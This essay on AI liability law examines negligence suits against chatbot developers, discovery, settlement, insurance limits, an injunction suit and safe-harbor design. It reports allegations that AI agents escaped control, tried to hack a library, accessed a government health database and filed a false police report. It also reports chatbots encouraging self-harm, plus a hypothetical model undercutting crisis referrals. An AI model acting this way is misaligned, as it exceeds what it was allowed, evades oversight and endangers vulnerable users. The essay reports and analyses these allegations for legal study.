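| Raine and the coordinated cases | No ruling found | Disputed | Disputed | Pending |
| Soelberg (federal suit) | No ruling found | No ruling found | No ruling found | Judge refused to pause or dismiss it in April 2026 |
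| Florida State University | Disputed | No ruling found | Disputed | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026 |

None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on what reasonable care requires of an AI developer. The closest ruling came in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought after ChatGPT generated a false claim for a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. The judge therefore applied a standard of care without having to decide what it required.

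Newer suits may also leave open how much testing is enough. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits also cover agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa's has a separate count about how OpenAI tests them. A court could find that OpenAI misled parents without ruling on how much testing the company should have done.

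### Whether "reasonable" has a meaning in software

Even if courts reach the question of whether a developer took reasonable care, they might struggle to answer it. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that the reasonableness test works well when a community shares norms and badly when opinion is deeply divided. Software has been a poor fit for the test because, despite long-running efforts to define reasonable development practices, factions still disagree, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than the others.

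Experts may agree more readily on what counts as careful AI development. Choi notes that commercial developers use fairly similar methods and belong to a small community. But there is less agreement on how to measure safety. NIST acknowledges in its framework a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Two experts could agree that a careful developer tests its model for hacking ability and then disagree about whether a particular test measured it.

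Choi suggests that courts judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of the profession. A doctor who follows a recognized minority school of thought has taken due care, even if most doctors disagree with the treatment. Under the same rule for AI, a jury would not have to choose between two respectable testing methods. Experts would also have to testify about what developers actually do, which would make those practices public.

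However, a few competing companies would set the custom for frontier AI, which would revive the defense that Judge Hand rejected in *The T.J. Hooper*. Choi would still hold developers liable for obviously unacceptable practices, and wants someone to compile a list of the worst ones, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity. Such a list would work as an unsafe harbor, which is easier to write than a safe harbor because experts who can't agree on the best test may well agree that releasing an untested agent is careless.

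### Evidence, delay and settlement

A family can read a teenager's chat history, but only the developer has records of what its safety team warned about before release. Tort law deals with this through discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. National Law Review predicts that lawyers in the coordinated ChatGPT cases will seek internal safety evaluations, red-teaming records and messages about product plans. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) explains that plaintiffs who don't know at the outset who made the important decision can sue several companies and use discovery to find out which of them controlled the risk.

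Discovery is a good reply to the worry that victims can't prove anything, but it has limits. A developer's records may not explain why its model produced a particular answer, and the developer may not know. Ordinary design-defect analysis involves finding a faulty feature and a feasible alternative, which is hard if nobody can trace the answer to a specific piece of programming. Discovery can still show what the developer tested, what it found and what it did next, and negligence law mostly concerns those questions.

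Lawyers often cannot share what they learn in discovery. Companies routinely get court orders that keep sensitive records confidential, and a settlement may require the lawyers to return or destroy their copies. A regulator or private body revising a list of safety practices might therefore learn nothing from a case, even if the plaintiffs' lawyers had read every relevant test result.

Courts also move more slowly than AI changes. The coordinated cases concern GPT-4o, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month the San Francisco court filed its coordination order, so any trial will be about a model that ChatGPT users can no longer choose. Och adds that industry practices change in the meantime, so courts have to reconstruct what was reasonable at an earlier time.

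How much a court's delay matters depends on what it decides. A ruling that GPT-4o needed a particular filter would be of little use by the time it arrived. A ruling that a developer must test long conversations as well as short ones before releasing a chatbot would apply just as well to the next model. Appellate courts can settle even broader questions. In 2026 the California Supreme Court held that drug makers have no duty to bring allegedly safer alternatives to market sooner, according to Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities*. That gives companies in the state a clear answer, but it came more than two decades after the 2004 development decision that patients sued Gilead over.

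Settlement is the more serious obstacle because it can prevent a ruling. A family may reasonably prefer a guaranteed payment now to years of litigation. The developer has a further reason to settle because it expects to face the same legal question again. It can pay generously in the cases it would probably lose and fight the ones it would probably win. Published decisions would then come mostly from weak claims and would give judges too favorable a picture of how developers behave.

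Prosecutors and advocacy groups can be less willing than families to settle for money, because many of them care more about changing conduct. Their cases can still end without a judgment. Bernard and Hendrix recount that state attorneys general settled similar claims with Meta in August 2026.

### Harm larger than the defendant can pay

Even when a court decides a case correctly, victims may not be fully compensated if the defendant runs out of money. In its October 2026 prospectus for investors, Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity to cover the harm (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurance can also fall short for much smaller losses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers,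 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Suppose an AI agent causes $500 billion of harm, and its developer has $49 billion in assets and $1 billion of insurance. If every victim wins and the court divides the money proportionally, each recovers 10 percent of their losses. Better judges or clearer precedents would not raise that figure, and a complete defense would lower it to zero.

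Courts can avoid this limit only by acting before the harm occurs. Negligence law rarely lets them, because risky conduct alone does not give anyone a claim, as Choi notes.

In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law, which lets a court order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents acting without human control tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped".

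An injunction would not depend on whether the companies could pay for a disaster. But a single trial judge would have to decide, on evidence that experts dispute and without any AI precedent, whether some of the world's most valuable companies may continue a large part of their work. A judge might more readily order something narrower, such as better isolation of test environments. The suit tests courts' capacity more than any of the chatbot cases does, and in early December it had barely begun.

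### What courts have managed before

People made similar objections to the first suits over social media. A California judge concluded that social media platforms were not products but let young users sue for negligence anyway. Judge Conway treated the design of the Character.AI app as a product, but not its words. These approaches conflict, and Och expects AI cases to produce more inconsistency between states. Still, both judges applied existing law to a new technology without waiting for a legislature.

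The social media litigation also shows how courts handle large numbers of claims. They hold bellwether trials, in which juries hear a few representative cases and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth. Lawyers were preparing another round in California in September 2026, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. In November a state appeals court ruled that four school districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims against the same companies. The courts have made progress on who may sue but have said less about how a careful company would design its app. Bellwether verdicts won't add much on that question because jurors don't give reasons.

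The Soelberg case is a small sign that judges can draw useful distinctions in AI cases too. OpenAI wanted the federal suit to give way to a related one in state court. Judge Seeborg refused, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about. He reasoned that a company might know that its chatbot encourages self-harm without knowing that it encourages violence against others. Legislators drafting a statute might well have put both risks under a single heading such as "mental health".

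Courts can influence developers without reaching a final judgment. In October 2025, five months after Judge Conway's ruling, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. No jury had found the company careless, and no statute listed the measure. The company was also facing a federal inquiry, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause. The change also doesn't show that uncertain liability leads to the right amount of care. Nolan reports that lawyers for the families worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots.

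Insurers can pass this pressure on to developers, because they have to set prices before the law is clear. An insurer that can't predict verdicts may ask a developer for test results and charge more if it finds them unsatisfactory. It may also refuse to cover the developer, which would remove one of the few outsiders with a financial reason to examine the developer's precautions.

### Ending a case before or after discovery

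A safe harbor could help courts by removing routine cases. If a statute specified what a chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide, judges would have more time for harder cases, such as those about AI agents that break into databases. Courts would save less time than one might expect from the number of lawsuits, because a defense to negligence claims would not stop attorneys general from suing over false statements about safety.

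A safe harbor can also deprive courts of information, depending on when its protection takes effect. A judge can usually dismiss a suit at the start only if the defense is clear from the complaint or from public records. A state register of certified models would often be enough for such a dismissal. If the developer has to prove that it carried out a list of practices, the plaintiffs will normally see some of its records before the judge rules on the defense. A safe harbor based on certification therefore prevents more litigation than one based on a list of practices, but it also keeps more of the developer's records out of court.

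Suppose a statute protects chatbot developers from liability if their models refer suicidal users to a crisis line. A teenager dies after months of conversations in which the chatbot gave the referral many times. The developer's internal tests show that after an hour of conversation, the model starts to undercut its referrals by agreeing that nobody else understands the user.

If the court dismisses the case at the start because the developer is certified, the family never sees those tests. The judge learns only about the certification, and whoever maintains the list has no reason to think that referrals are failing. If certification instead creates a rebuttable presumption that the court examines after discovery, the family's lawyers find the test results and can use them to show that the practice didn't work. The family may still lose on causation, but someone outside the company now knows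 about the flaw.

That knowledge is expensive to obtain. Suppose developers that followed the list face 20 suits, and in two of them internal records would show that a listed practice is faulty. As in the earlier example, defending a suit costs $200,000 if a judge dismisses it early and $3 million if it goes through discovery.

| When the court applies the protection | Cost of defending 20 suits | Faulty practices found, on average |
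|---|---|---|
| At the start | $4 million | 0 |
| After discovery | $60 million | 2 |
| After discovery in four suits picked at random, at the start in the other 16 | $15.2 million | 0.4 |

Allowing discovery in every suit costs an extra $56 million in total, or $28 million for each faulty practice found. That is worth paying if correcting a faulty practice prevents more than $28 million in harm, which seems likely for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and doubtful for a rarely used product. Allowing discovery in only four suits, picked at random, costs the same on average per faulty practice found and usually finds none. Test cases save money only when many suits concern the same practice, so that examining the records once shows whether it was faulty for all of them. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are like this, since they concern one company and largely one model. A legislature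 could let a few suits over each type of injury go through discovery before the safe harbor applied to the rest.

### Pairing protection with incident reports

Another option is to end protected cases early but make the developer disclose what a lawsuit might have revealed. To use the safe harbor, the developer would have to send a regulator a report on the injury, including the model version, the relevant test results and how the listed practice performed. In the crisis line example, the family would still lose its claim, but the people who revise the list would learn that referrals fail in long conversations, and would learn it sooner than through a trial. Most of what the four advocacy groups allege about particular agent incidents comes from news reports published within weeks or months of the events, before any court had ordered discovery.

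A safe harbor for chatbots would need its own reporting duty, since laws such as Illinois's SB 315 leave out most chatbot injuries.

Developers would object that a candid report gives the next plaintiff a case against them. Federal aviation law partly addresses this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about crashes, but the law keeps its reports out of damages suits. Victims can still prove the same facts with other evidence. An AI statute could likewise exclude the incident report while leaving the underlying test results open to discovery in any suit that the safe harbor did not cover.

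A regulator reading a developer's report is a weaker check than an opposing lawyer, who is paid to find what the company left out. The statute could partly make up for this by withdrawing protection when a report omits something important, and by letting the regulator inspect the original records in a random sample of cases. It would also have to set when the reporting period begins. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups allege in their complaint that OpenAI took days to discover the July escape of its agents. If the deadline runs only from discovery, a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets extra time, so the deadline should run from the incident, with an extension for developers that can show they were looking for such incidents.
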